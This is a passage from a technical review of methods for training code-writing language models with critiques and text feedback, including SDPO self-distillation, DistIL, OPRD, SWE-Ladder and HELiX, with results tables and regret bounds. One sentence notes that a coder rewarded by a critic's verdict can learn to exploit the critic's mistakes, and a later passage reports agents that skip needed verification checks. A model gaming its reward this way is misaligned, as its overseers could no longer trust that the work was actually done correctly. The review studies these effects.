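With Opus itself as the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6 percent of the tasks when Opus could give detailed instructions and 26.8 percent when it gave only general guidance. Much of the difference came from copying. In 23 of 50 sessions with detailed advice, the agent took more than 30 percent of its final patch directly from the critic, so the critic was doing part of the task. This happened in only one of 50 sessions with general advice. The eight-billion-parameter critic did slightly better when trained on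 general guidance, probably because it was too small to learn to write reliable code.

### A critique with a calibrated score

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a coder and a critic together. The critic reads a program and writes a short diagnosis before predicting whether the program will pass. The probability it assigns to "pass" becomes the program's score. The critic learns to predict the verdict, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure.

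The coder's advantage combines the verdicts with these scores:

advantage = A + αρS

Here A is the usual GRPO advantage, and S is the critic's score, standardized within the group in the same way. The constant α is 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between scores and verdicts within the group, so the critic has more influence on tasks where it agrees with the tests.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and the critic scores them 0.9 and 0.8. One failed attempt is a near miss and scores 0.6, and the other five score 0.2. Under GRPO alone, every failure has an advantage of −0.58. The correlation between the critic's scores and the pass-fail results is 0.87, and the combined formula gives −0.29 for the near miss and −0.90 for the other failures. If all eight attempts fail, the correlation is undefined, so the formula gives no basis for trusting the critic on tasks the model never solves.

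With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 48.3 percent on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9 percent for GRPO without a critic. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, it solved 18.3 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for GRPO. The six-benchmark average fell to 45.2 percent when the critic's scores were left out of the coder's training, and to 46.0 percent when they were given the same weight on every task.

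These gains come mostly from the number, because the coder reads the written diagnosis only at test time, and only after every candidate the system has run has failed. Limiting the system to one round of candidates reduced the average to 46.9 percent, so later rounds contributed about 1.4 points.

The trained critic's predicted chances of passing were fairly well calibrated. They differed from the actual pass rates by about six percentage points on average, compared with 21 for an untrained critic. Its F1 score for naming the type of failure was 64.6 out of 100, up from 38.2. The types are broad, such as a timeout or a failed assertion, and test output already reveals them, so this score does not show how often the critic finds the cause of a failure.

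### When critiques do harm

A critique can lead a model to change a program that was already correct. Let p be the share of programs that are correct at the start, f the share of wrong programs that revision fixes, and b the share of correct programs that it breaks. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)f − pb

The same critic can therefore raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, five rounds of critiques by GPT-4o fixed about 20 percent of Qwen's wrong programs and broke about 10 percent of its correct ones. Since 78 percent of the programs were correct at the start, accuracy fell by 3.2 points. If only 8 percent had been correct, the same rates would have raised accuracy by about 17 points.

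Reliable tests make b zero, because the system can stop when a program passes. Without them, the critic has to decide when to stop, which is difficult even for a trained critic. After training, Xie and colleagues' critic had an average F1 score of 69 out of 100 at judging whether programs were correct, up from 61 before. If a critic's verdict also serves as the reward, the coder can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

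A critic also has to be capable enough for the task. In preliminary experiments without training, Xie and colleagues found that critics weaker than the generator usually lowered its success rate, even when they had test output. The later results with GPT-4o show that training can overcome this problem on some benchmarks.

Stronger code models may depend less on which critic reviews their code. *A-ProS* (2026) paired GPT-4 and GPT-5 with three different critics on problems from the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. The relative gap between results with the best and worst critics was 22.6 percent for GPT-4 and 5.9 percent for GPT-5. In Yen and colleagues' coding experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from being told only that its program had failed, because it could work out the reason itself. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash gained little from the same feedback. Yen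 and colleagues recommend focusing feedback on requirements the agent would not discover through its own reasoning.

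## Turning feedback text into changes to the model

Feedback text can also change the model itself. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on programs rewritten in response to human critiques. This requires a second program for every failed attempt, and the training doesn't single out the tokens that fixed the bug. Self-distillation skips the rewrite and uses the feedback to re-evaluate each token of the program the model has already written.

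### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model attempts a task, and the verifier returns text feedback. The system then builds a second prompt from the task and the feedback, which can also include a passing program from the same group of attempts. It computes the probability the model would assign to each token of the original attempt given this second prompt. The researchers call the network the self-teacher when the feedback is in its prompt and the student when it is not.

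Training brings the student's predictions closer to the self-teacher's. At a given position in the program, let p(v) be the student's probability for the next token v, and q(v) the self-teacher's. SDPO measures the gap between them with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical:

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The optimizer holds q fixed and adjusts the weights to shrink this sum. Differentiating it gives two terms. One is the total change in the student's probabilities, which must be zero because they always add up to 1. The other is Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) ∇log p(v), where ∇log p(v) is the change in the weights that makes token v more likely. Reducing the gap means moving in the opposite direction, which turns the ratio upside down:

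update = Σ p(v) A(v) ∇log p(v), where A(v) = log(q(v) / p(v))

This is a policy gradient with A(v) as the advantage. The advantage is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for tokens that it makes less likely.

Suppose the self-teacher rereads the interval function with the failing case [[1, 3], [3, 5]] in view. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

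| Possible token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` in line 4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| `<=` in line 4 | 0.08 | 0.68 | +2.14 |
| `return` in the last line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The update lowers the probability of the faulty operator, raises that of the correct one, and leaves the probabilities of the tokens in the return statement unchanged. GRPO would give every token of this program the same advantage, about −0.26 if one of 16 attempts passed and 0 if none did. GRPO can also reinforce "<=" only if at least one attempt contains it, whereas SDPO can reinforce a token that the model assigned some probability but never sampled.

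The example assumes that the model can infer the right operator from the failing case. If it attributes the failure to the wrong line, the update will change that line instead. The reward cannot correct this mistake because it is not part of the formula.

SDPO takes only slightly longer per step than GRPO, since computing probabilities for existing text is much faster than generating new text. To save memory, it compares only the student's most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

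The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it always used the newest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 49.3 percent when the teacher used a slow-moving average of the student's weights, and 48.8 percent when it stayed frozen at the starting weights. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the teacher improving during training.

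### Results on LiveCodeBench

The main coding experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with LeetCode-style test output as feedback. Over 80 training steps, accuracy rose from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent with SDPO and to 41.2 percent with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

Training and validation used the same 131 problems, and the model trained on feedback from a random half of the validation tests. The result measures how quickly each method learns to solve a fixed set of problems, with some check against overfitting to the visible tests. It doesn't measure how well either model would do on new problems. The comparison between the two methods is still informative because GRPO trained under the same conditions.

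Hübotter and colleagues also tried the older approach of training on the self-teacher's passing programs. It reached 42.7 percent, although it used twice as many generated programs as SDPO for the same number of steps. On four tests of other abilities, such as following instructions and general knowledge, the average score fell from 43.5 percent to 42.4 with SDPO, 41.8 with GRPO and 41.4 with the older approach.

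In the Qwen3 family, SDPO's advantage was small for the smallest models and grew with model size. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Small models may be poor at working out what an error message implies, which would explain both results.

The researchers also combined the methods, weighting GRPO's advantage at 0.9 and SDPO's at 0.1. The mixture helped the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but did slightly worse than SDPO alone on stronger models.

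### Separating richer content from denser credit

SDPO differs from GRPO in the information it uses and in how it distributes credit. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in the attempt received the same value, as in GRPO. This version still outperformed GRPO, which indicates that the feedback helps even without credit for individual tokens. Giving each position its own advantage improved the result further, and the full method, which also scores alternative tokens at each position, did best.

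A separate experiment tested denser credit without richer feedback. On science questions and tool-use tasks, the verifier returned only a verdict, and the self-teacher read a successful attempt from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2 percent and GRPO 66.6 percent. Unlike the coding experiment, this one tested the models on questions held out of training. Both methods had the same attempts and verdicts, but the self-teacher could compare a failed answer with a correct one and adjust the credit for individual tokens.

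On the coding problems, the researchers varied the information the self-teacher read. The table gives the self-teacher's accuracy before training, when it wrote new programs with that information, and the student's accuracy after training.

| What the self-teacher reads | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A passing program by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
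| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

These runs lasted up to 60 steps, while GRPO's 41.2 percent comes from step 80, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give no evidence that test output alone beats a pass-fail reward. The passing program, which can be identified from a pass-fail verdict, was more useful than the test output, and the large gain came from having both.

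The reason may be that the two kinds of feedback cover different problems. As described, SDPO's standard prompt includes test output only when no attempt in the group has passed. If the combined version worked this way, the model learned from a passing program on problems it could sometimes solve and from test output on the others.

Repeating the original attempt in the prompt made the self-teacher more likely to stick with it. Of the new programs it wrote, 30 percent produced the same output as the failed attempt, compared with 10 percent without the repetition. The student's choices also became less varied.

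### Learning before the first pass

Because test output is available even when every attempt fails, SDPO can update a model on problems it has never solved. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training the model on one hard problem at a time until it found a solution or reached 2,750 attempts. They compared SDPO with independent attempts and with a single long conversation in which the model could read feedback on its earlier attempts.

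On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for independent attempts and 35.6 percent for the conversation. The self-teacher could rarely solve these problems when given one feedback message. Training the student to match the self-teacher could still improve the student, and the next round started from the improved student.

SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods to reach a 22 percent chance of success on the nine very hard problems. The average saving was smaller over a larger set of 19 hard problems that included these nine. SDPO averaged 894 attempts and independent sampling averaged 1,145, counting unsolved runs as 2,750. SDPO needed more attempts than independent sampling on eight of the 19. Much of the average gain came from a few problems with large savings, including one that took SDPO 24 attempts instead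 of 327.

### Updates that favor worse actions

SDPO relies on the assumption that moving toward a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can be false. Their counterexample has three actions, and the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student. The last two columns of the table show how fast each action's probability starts to change under an SDPO-style update and under an update that moves the student straight toward the teacher.

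| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | SDPO-style update | Straight toward teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.128 | +0.250 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.643 | −0.400 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.515 | +0.150 |
| Average reward | – | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.194 | +0.050 |

The teacher makes the mediocre action nine times less likely, so the logarithm of the ratio is large and the SDPO-style update sharply lowers that action's probability. The lost probability goes to the other two actions, mostly to the bad one, which the student already chooses half the time, so the average reward falls.

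The proof concerns only the direction of one small step. If the teacher stayed fixed and training continued, the student in this example would eventually match it and end with the higher reward. In practice the self-teacher changes along with the student, so this outcome is not guaranteed.

Agrawal and colleagues identify another weakness in how SDPO assigns credit. SDPO compares the student and teacher at each token but ignores how that token affects what comes later. Suppose an agent chooses a data structure in line 2 that makes a correct solution impossible by line 20. The self-teacher's token probabilities may differ from the student's at line 20 but be similar at line 2. In a two-step example, they prove that this can leave the student at an average reward of 1/3 when 2/5 is possible.

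Their alternative, DistIL, builds on DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what the expert would have done in the same situation. DistIL minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ q(v) log p(v), which weights each token by the teacher's probability rather than the student's. Under idealized conditions, a small update then moves the student straight toward the teacher, as in the last column of the table. DistIL also counts later disagreement between student and teacher against the earlier tokens that led to it. It needs only samples of the teacher's choices, so the teacher could be a person or a model whose probabilities are unavailable.

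DistIL scored 48.2 percent on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B and SDPO's settings, compared with 46.7 percent for SDPO and 40.5 percent for GRPO. The gap between DistIL and SDPO is about two of the 131 problems. The gap was larger on science questions, where DistIL averaged 76.1 percent and SDPO 73.0 percent after five hours of training.

These comparisons change both the divergence and the credit for later tokens, so they do not show which change helped. Hübotter and colleagues had tried accounting for later disagreement and found no measurable gain. The mathematical objection is sound, but on these coding problems it seems to matter much less than the choice between SDPO and GRPO.

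### When fuller feedback makes training worse

The guarantee for DistIL also requires the feedback to make the teacher better than the student on average. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, studied agents for which feedback made the teacher barely better. Their benchmarks were τ-bench Retail, where the agent serves customers using a shop's tools, and AppWorld, where it writes code to complete tasks across several simulated apps.

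The researchers gave SDPO either the environment's ordinary responses or fuller feedback, which added the correct outcome of the task and whether the agent had succeeded. The table shows success rates for models with four and eight billion parameters. For τ-bench, a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

| Training | τ-bench, 4B | τ-bench, 8B | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
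| None | 27.2% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO, ordinary responses | 30.4% | 36.8% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| SDPO, fuller feedback | 22.5% | 30.6% | 14.3% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 39.1% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| SELF | 38.7% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 35.7% |

With fuller feedback, SDPO left both models worse than before training. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that a teacher that is given the correct outcome doesn't need to look anything up, so its predictions may favor acting immediately. A student that imitates those predictions would then skip checks that it needs, since it isn't given the outcome.

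Even with ordinary responses, the smaller model gained little from SDPO. A related test suggests that it was poor at using the feedback. After training by self-distillation alone, the model solved 29.4 percent of the τ-bench tasks as the student and 30.1 percent as the teacher, which could also read the feedback, so the student had almost nothing to gain from imitating the teacher.

Guo and colleagues' own method, SELF, adds a second exercise in which the model learns to predict the environment's response to each action in a session. For instance, an agent that requests a refund for an order would practice predicting whether the shop's system accepts the request. With this exercise, the teacher solved 46.7 percent of the tasks and the student 38.7 percent.

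Prediction helped only when combined with self-distillation. Training the smaller model on prediction alone lowered its success rate on τ-bench from 27.2 to 20.1 percent. The best teacher did not produce the best student. Giving prediction half as much weight raised the teacher's success rate to 49.1 percent but lowered the student's to 36.5 percent.

During reinforcement learning, *CodeRL+* (2025) trains the model to infer the values that variables in its own programs take when the programs run. For the interval function and the input [[1, 3], [3, 5]], the model would have to work out that `merged` ends up holding two intervals instead of one. Running the program gives the correct answer, so this training needs neither a human critic nor a self-teacher.

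This approach trains the model to trace code step by step, a skill that SDPO assumes it already has. A model that can trace the faulty function is more likely to see why "<" leaves touching intervals separate. *CodeRL+* keeps the pass-fail reward and reports a modest average relative improvement of 4.6 percent in pass@1 over its baselines, which would raise a score of 40 percent to about 42.

### Dilution in long sessions

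In a short program, a wrong operator can account for most of the disagreement between student and self-teacher. But a session on a software project may contain tens of thousands of tokens, and the feedback can slightly change the probabilities of nearly all of them. Suppose the decisive mistake takes up 20 tokens, each with an advantage of magnitude 2, and another 20,000 tokens each have an advantage of magnitude 0.01. The magnitudes total 40 for the mistake and 200 for the other tokens, so small differences in wording could influence the update more than the mistake does.

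Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, report this problem in agents that repair code that does not compile. The researchers tried two forms of distillation from a model that could read a hint available only during training, and both did worse than GRPO. With one, the agent tended to end its sessions too early, and with the other, its choices became too uniform and its tool use deteriorated. They conclude that unimportant tokens diluted the signal.

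Unlike SDPO, which gives each token its own advantage, their versions added up the disagreement over a session's tokens and subtracted the total from GRPO's reward. The comparison therefore does not directly test per-token advantages, but it does show that token-level disagreement can be a poor measure of how well a long session went.

Scoring whole steps worked better. When a session ended with code that compiled, a judge model scored each step (a tool call) from 0 to 1 on whether it moved toward the repair and produced new information. Steps were weighted in proportion to their scores if the session had a positive advantage, while low-scoring steps received more of the penalty if the advantage was negative. Adding these weights to GRPO raised accuracy from 48 to 53 percent and shortened the average session from 23.5 to 17.0 steps.

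This remedy depends on the judge and on a reference repair for the judge to compare against. These tasks had no tests, so a model also decided whether a patch that compiled had the same effect as the reference.

A broader comparison gives further reason for caution. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten self-distillation methods against GRPO on household tasks, science experiments, web searches and online shopping. The study trained models of three sizes under the same conditions, in 132 runs that took about 12,100 GPU-hours. GRPO averaged 49.7 across the 12 combinations of benchmark and model size. Two of the ten methods did better, averaging 54.3 and 51.3, and the other eight did worse.

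Results also varied widely between settings. One method that adds a distillation term to GRPO scored highest on the shopping benchmark at all three model sizes. On the household tasks, however, training with it reduced the four-billion-parameter model's success rate from 34.1 percent to 1.5 percent. In the version tested, the added term did not depend on the teacher's scores, so information from the teacher cannot explain the method's success at shopping.

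Zhong and colleagues didn't test SDPO or use a coding benchmark, and they trained each method only once per setting. Their repeated evaluations measure how much a finished model's score varies, but not how much scores would vary between training runs. The study therefore doesn't overturn SDPO's result on LiveCodeBench, but it makes isolated gains from related methods less convincing, since all ten it tested beat GRPO in at least some settings.

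### Methods for software repositories

On-Policy Reminder Distillation (OPRD) (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) deals with dilution by limiting when the teacher can read feedback. The agent first works on a repository without help. If it fails, the system turns the session and the final test results into reminders. A global reminder states a lesson from the tests and stays in the teacher's context throughout. A local reminder concerns one tool response, such as an error the agent ignored, and the teacher can read it only while evaluating the agent's next turn.

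The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on failed sessions and to repeat what it did on successful ones. After training, the agent works without reminders.

Before this stage, Luo and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 successful coding sessions and 2,000 examples of following reminders. The reminder examples address the problem of a teacher that cannot use the feedback it receives. The model acted on 49.3 percent of reminders after training on the coding sessions alone, and on 77.1 percent after training on both.

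The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and the average share across SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. All results are for the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 36.6% |
| Successful coding sessions | 53.6% | 39.3% |
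| Then reminder-following examples | 55.8% | 41.6% |
| Then distillation on all sessions | 59.6% | 46.0% |
| Then full OPRD, instead of distillation on all sessions | 61.2% | 47.9% |

The average rose by 11.3 points. The initial supervised training added 5.0, applying distillation to successes as well as failures added 4.4, and treating successes separately added the last 1.9. On 200 validation tasks, errors of the kinds that the reminders address, such as ignoring tool output or editing unrelated code, fell from 446 to 222.

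With a nine-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 44.4 to 55.9 percent. These are substantial gains on real repair tasks. However, the main comparisons include neither GRPO nor a version that learned only from its successful sessions, so they do not show how much better OPRD is than training with the verdict alone.

*SWE-Ladder* (2026) compares its method with GRPO and tests whether a teacher can have too much information. Its teacher reads parts of a verified repair instead of messages from the agent's own run. Rules label each of the agent's steps as locating the fault, reproducing the failure or writing the patch. For steps that locate the fault, the teacher receives the names of the changed files and the original lines, but not the new code. For steps that reproduce the failure, it receives the relevant tests, and for steps that write the patch, it receives the repair itself.

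For the first 30 rounds of training, distillation applies only to steps that locate the fault. For the next 20, it applies only to steps that reproduce the failure, and for the last 20, only to steps that write the patch. GRPO trains on whole sessions throughout, so the final verdict still affects the model.

The next table gives results on SWE-bench Verified for a different four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. R2E-Gym and OpenHands are software frameworks that supply the agent's tools and instructions.

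| Training | R2E-Gym | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| GRPO | 10.4% | 11.2% |
| GRPO, teacher always reads the full repair | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Ladder | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Splitting the repair into stages mattered, and so did their order. With R2E-Gym, training all three stages at once gave 12.4 percent, and reversing their order gave 11.4 percent.

The agent's behavior suggests why the full repair was less useful. Before training, the agent reran its reproduction script successfully after its last edit on 22.6 percent of tasks. This share fell to 16.2 percent after training with a teacher that always read the full repair, and rose to 30.0 percent with SWE-Ladder. A teacher that has read the repair has little need for checks, so it may recommend them less often. The same mechanism could explain why fuller feedback harmed SDPO in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

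The GRPO baseline was weak, however. Its average session with R2E-Gym grew from 26.5 to 82.9 steps, and only 36 percent of sessions ended before reaching a resource limit. Some of SWE-Ladder's advantage over GRPO may come from avoiding this breakdown, since its sessions averaged 19.3 steps and 98.6 percent finished. SWE-Ladder's lead over the full-repair teacher with R2E-Gym is 20 of the 500 tasks.

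*SWE-Ladder* also needs more information than a verifier normally provides. Test output would show the failing behavior, but usually not every file and line that needs to change. The method therefore suits training tasks built from accepted pull requests, which come with a working fix.

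## How many attempts richer feedback can save

The savings from richer feedback vary widely in experiments. SDPO, for example, saved many attempts on some problems and none on others. A guessing game shows how large the savings can be in principle and what they depend on.

### Guessing a string of bits

Suppose a learner has to find a hidden string of 20 bits, one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possibilities. If the verifier returns only pass or fail, each failure rules out one string, so a learner that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 guesses on average. If the verifier marks each bit as right or wrong, the learner can flip the wrong bits and succeed by its second guess. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) use this game in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* to show that the gap can be exponential, since the number of guesses for L bits grows like 2^L with pass-fail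 feedback but stays constant with bit-by-bit feedback.

A graded score also works well here, because if the verifier returns the number of correct bits, the learner can flip one bit at a time and keep each change that raises the count. This takes at most 21 guesses, but it works only because each bit adds to the count independently. A program's tests rarely correspond to separate parts of its code, which is one reason pass rates help much less in practice.

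A language model also starts with far better guesses. If it had a 90 percent chance of getting each bit right, it would guess the whole string correctly 12 percent of the time and need about eight independent attempts on average. Bit-by-bit feedback would then save about six attempts instead of half a million. Richer feedback can therefore save the most attempts on tasks that the model has almost no chance of solving by itself.

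### Learning from feedback in words

Xu and colleagues extend this reasoning to feedback in natural language. In each round, an agent chooses an action, such as submitting a program, and reads a text response. The action also earns a reward that the agent never sees.

In this framework, a hypothesis is a description of the task that determines the reward and feedback for every action. In the guessing game, each of the million strings corresponds to one hypothesis. For the interval function, one hypothesis might be that touching intervals should merge, and another that they should stay separate. The agent needs a way to check each hypothesis against the feedback it has received so far. A hypothesis that passes this check is consistent with that feedback but may still be false.

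The difficulty of a problem depends on its transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action could still surprise the agent. An action could surprise the agent if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but predict clearly different rewards for it. With bit-by-bit feedback, the dimension is 1, because the feedback on one guess leaves only one possible string.

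Xu and colleagues also calculate the dimension for a solution with L steps and S options per step, where only one sequence is correct. The table's last column gives the values for ten steps with five options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Dimension grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 9,765,625 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
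| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from locating the first mistake, much as a compiler does when it reports the first syntax error. These figures do not apply directly to code, because a failed test usually doesn't locate the mistake and many different programs can be correct.

### The HELiX algorithm and its guarantee

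Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback reasonably well. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining hypothesis. Either that action does well, or the feedback on it helps eliminate the hypothesis that predicted the high reward.

The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent loses over T rounds compared with always choosing the best action. If d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ noticeably from one another, then, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

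regret ≤ T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero, but halving the bound on that average takes 16 times as many rounds. When the consistency check measures a squared prediction error, T^(3/4) improves to √T, and halving the average bound takes only four times as many.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback lets the agent tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, it is never harder to learn from, by this measure, than the reward alone. The theorem applies to a learner that interprets feedback correctly and chooses actions accordingly. It does not cover a model that changes its weights to imitate a better-informed teacher, so it does not rule out the result of Guo and colleagues' experiments, in which fuller feedback left SDPO worse than no training.

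The guarantee for HELiX requires that the true hypothesis is among the candidates, that the agent can work out the reward each hypothesis implies, and that its consistency check is right on average. If the check has a systematic error, the bound gains a term proportional to T, so the average loss may never reach zero. A critic that regularly attributes failures to the wrong line could cause such an error.

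A practical version of HELiX has a language model write three hypotheses, propose the best action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this version earned more reward than the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action per turn, but it used about four times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at 96 percent of the steps.

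HELiX does not change the model's weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) gives an early analysis of using feedback to update the weights, based on a simplified model trained on a fixed distribution of attempts. With rewards alone, even the passing attempts may change the model's internal representation along nearly a single direction. Training the model to predict critiques supplies information about the other directions, which could help even if the model never practices revising its work.

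### Why longer messages need not help more

The value of a message depends on what it reveals about the correct program that the agent does not already know. Let B be the correct behavior, K what the agent knows, and M the message. With H for entropy, the average information a message provides is

H(B | K) − H(B | K, M)

This is the agent's uncertainty before reading the message minus its uncertainty afterward. The length of the message does not appear in the formula.

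Suppose the description of the interval task doesn't say how to handle touching intervals, and the agent thinks it equally likely that they should merge or stay separate. The failing input [[1, 3], [3, 5]], with its expected output, shows which is correct. This is one bit of information, and three of the ten tests depend on it. Adding a second failing input, [[2, 6], [6, 9]], would double the length of the message but provide almost no new information.

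If the task description states the rule, even the first failing input provides no new information about the correct behavior. It can still save the agent work by showing where its program fails, unless the agent would have found that input itself.

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program crashed. Suppose a version of the interval function begins with `merged = [intervals[0]]`, which crashes on an empty list. The trace might run to 40 lines, but most of them would describe the test runner's own code and be the same for any crash in this function. The useful parts are the line number in the agent's file and the error, an index out of range. The agent can infer from these that the tests include an empty list.

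A vague critique can be even less useful. "The function should handle edge cases more carefully" is true of almost every faulty program, so it rules out very little. "Merge intervals that share an endpoint" is shorter and identifies the missing behavior.

Xu and colleagues give a similar example with a coin that lands heads 0, 10 or 50 percent of the time. If the agent guesses heads and is told only "miss", it can't rule out any of the three possibilities. If it is also told that the coin seems to favor tails, it has evidence against 50 percent.

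The formula measures what a perfect reasoner could learn, but a real agent may learn little from the failing input if it cannot trace how its code produced the wrong output.

### When the final result is almost enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare outcome supervision, where the learner sees only the total reward for an attempt, with process supervision, where it sees the reward for each step. They prove that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder when the learner works from a suitable collection of recorded attempts. This result seems to contradict that of the guessing game.

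Jia and colleagues fit a model of the step rewards so that their sums match the recorded totals. The learner then uses its estimates in place of the missing step rewards. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals, which requires many receipts with different combinations of items.

The number of attempts sufficient for accurate estimates grows roughly like

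H³ × C × log R / ε²

Here H is the number of steps, R is the number of candidate reward models, and ε is the acceptable error in a policy's estimated total reward. C measures coverage and is large if the policy under evaluation often takes steps that are rare in the recorded attempts.

The two kinds of supervision are similar in that the formula grows as a power of H instead of exponentially, but the difference can still be large in practice. Making a session ten times longer multiplies H³ by 1,000, although this is an upper limit and the number of attempts actually needed may be much lower.

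The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards. The count of correct bits, which made the guessing game easy, is such a sum, but a pass-fail verdict is not a sum of separate scores for each bit. If every partial string is treated as a different situation, the whole reward can go to the last bit, but the step rewards are then 0 until the end, so seeing them would not help. Bit-by-bit correction helps because it adds information that no division of the pass-fail reward contains.

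Coverage is also a problem in the guessing game. Random guesses produce the correct string about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues point out a similar difficulty for language models when each token is treated as a step. The situation at each step then includes all the text so far, so covering the steps well requires covering entire attempts well. No realistic collection of attempts could do that for a software session with thousands of tokens.

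Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect new attempts as they learn. When a related coverage condition holds, their bound on the number of attempts needed with total rewards is within roughly a factor of H of a standard bound for step rewards. Without good coverage, the gap can be exponential even in problems with only two steps. In their two-step examples, the reward function depends on d unknown numbers. An agent given step rewards can learn to a fixed accuracy in about d² attempts, while any method that uses only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

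A system that can restart from the middle of an attempt can estimate step rewards from final results. It runs several continuations from the points just before and just after a step, then estimates how much the step changed the expected result. Jia and colleagues prove that using this change, called the step's advantage, as the reward leaves the best policy the same. Using the expected result after the step without subtracting the expected result before it can favor a worse policy. The extra continuations require computation that may not show up in a count of training attempts.

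### Counting attempts, tokens and time

The choice of measure can determine which method looks more efficient. Suppose one system writes 12 independent drafts of a program and another writes 6 drafts in a conversation with test feedback, and both succeed equally often. The task description takes 500 tokens, each draft 1,000 and each feedback message 200. The second system rereads the whole conversation before each new draft.

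| Measure | 12 independent drafts | Six drafts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier calls | 12 | 6 |
| Tokens written by the model | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens read and written | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| Time, with enough parallel hardware | 1 draft | 6 drafts |

Feedback halves the verifier calls and the tokens written, but it increases the total number of tokens and takes six times as long. Storing the results of processing earlier text would reduce the computation needed to reread it. Saving verifier calls would matter most if each test run took an hour of scarce laboratory time, and much less in Cui and colleagues' training run, where the tests were quick.

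A fair comparison therefore includes several of these measures, along with the compute and human time needed to produce the feedback. A critique can reduce the number of attempts, but producing it may require a second model to read a long session or a person to spend half an hour on one program.

### Learning by rewriting the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest savings in attempts. The method improves a system's prompt without changing the model's weights. It runs the system on a few training tasks, then gives a model the current prompt, a record of each attempt, the scores and written feedback. The model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.

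GEPA builds on prompts that achieve the top score on at least one validation task, which preserves different strategies. Across four benchmarks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

The table compares GEPA with GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
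|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
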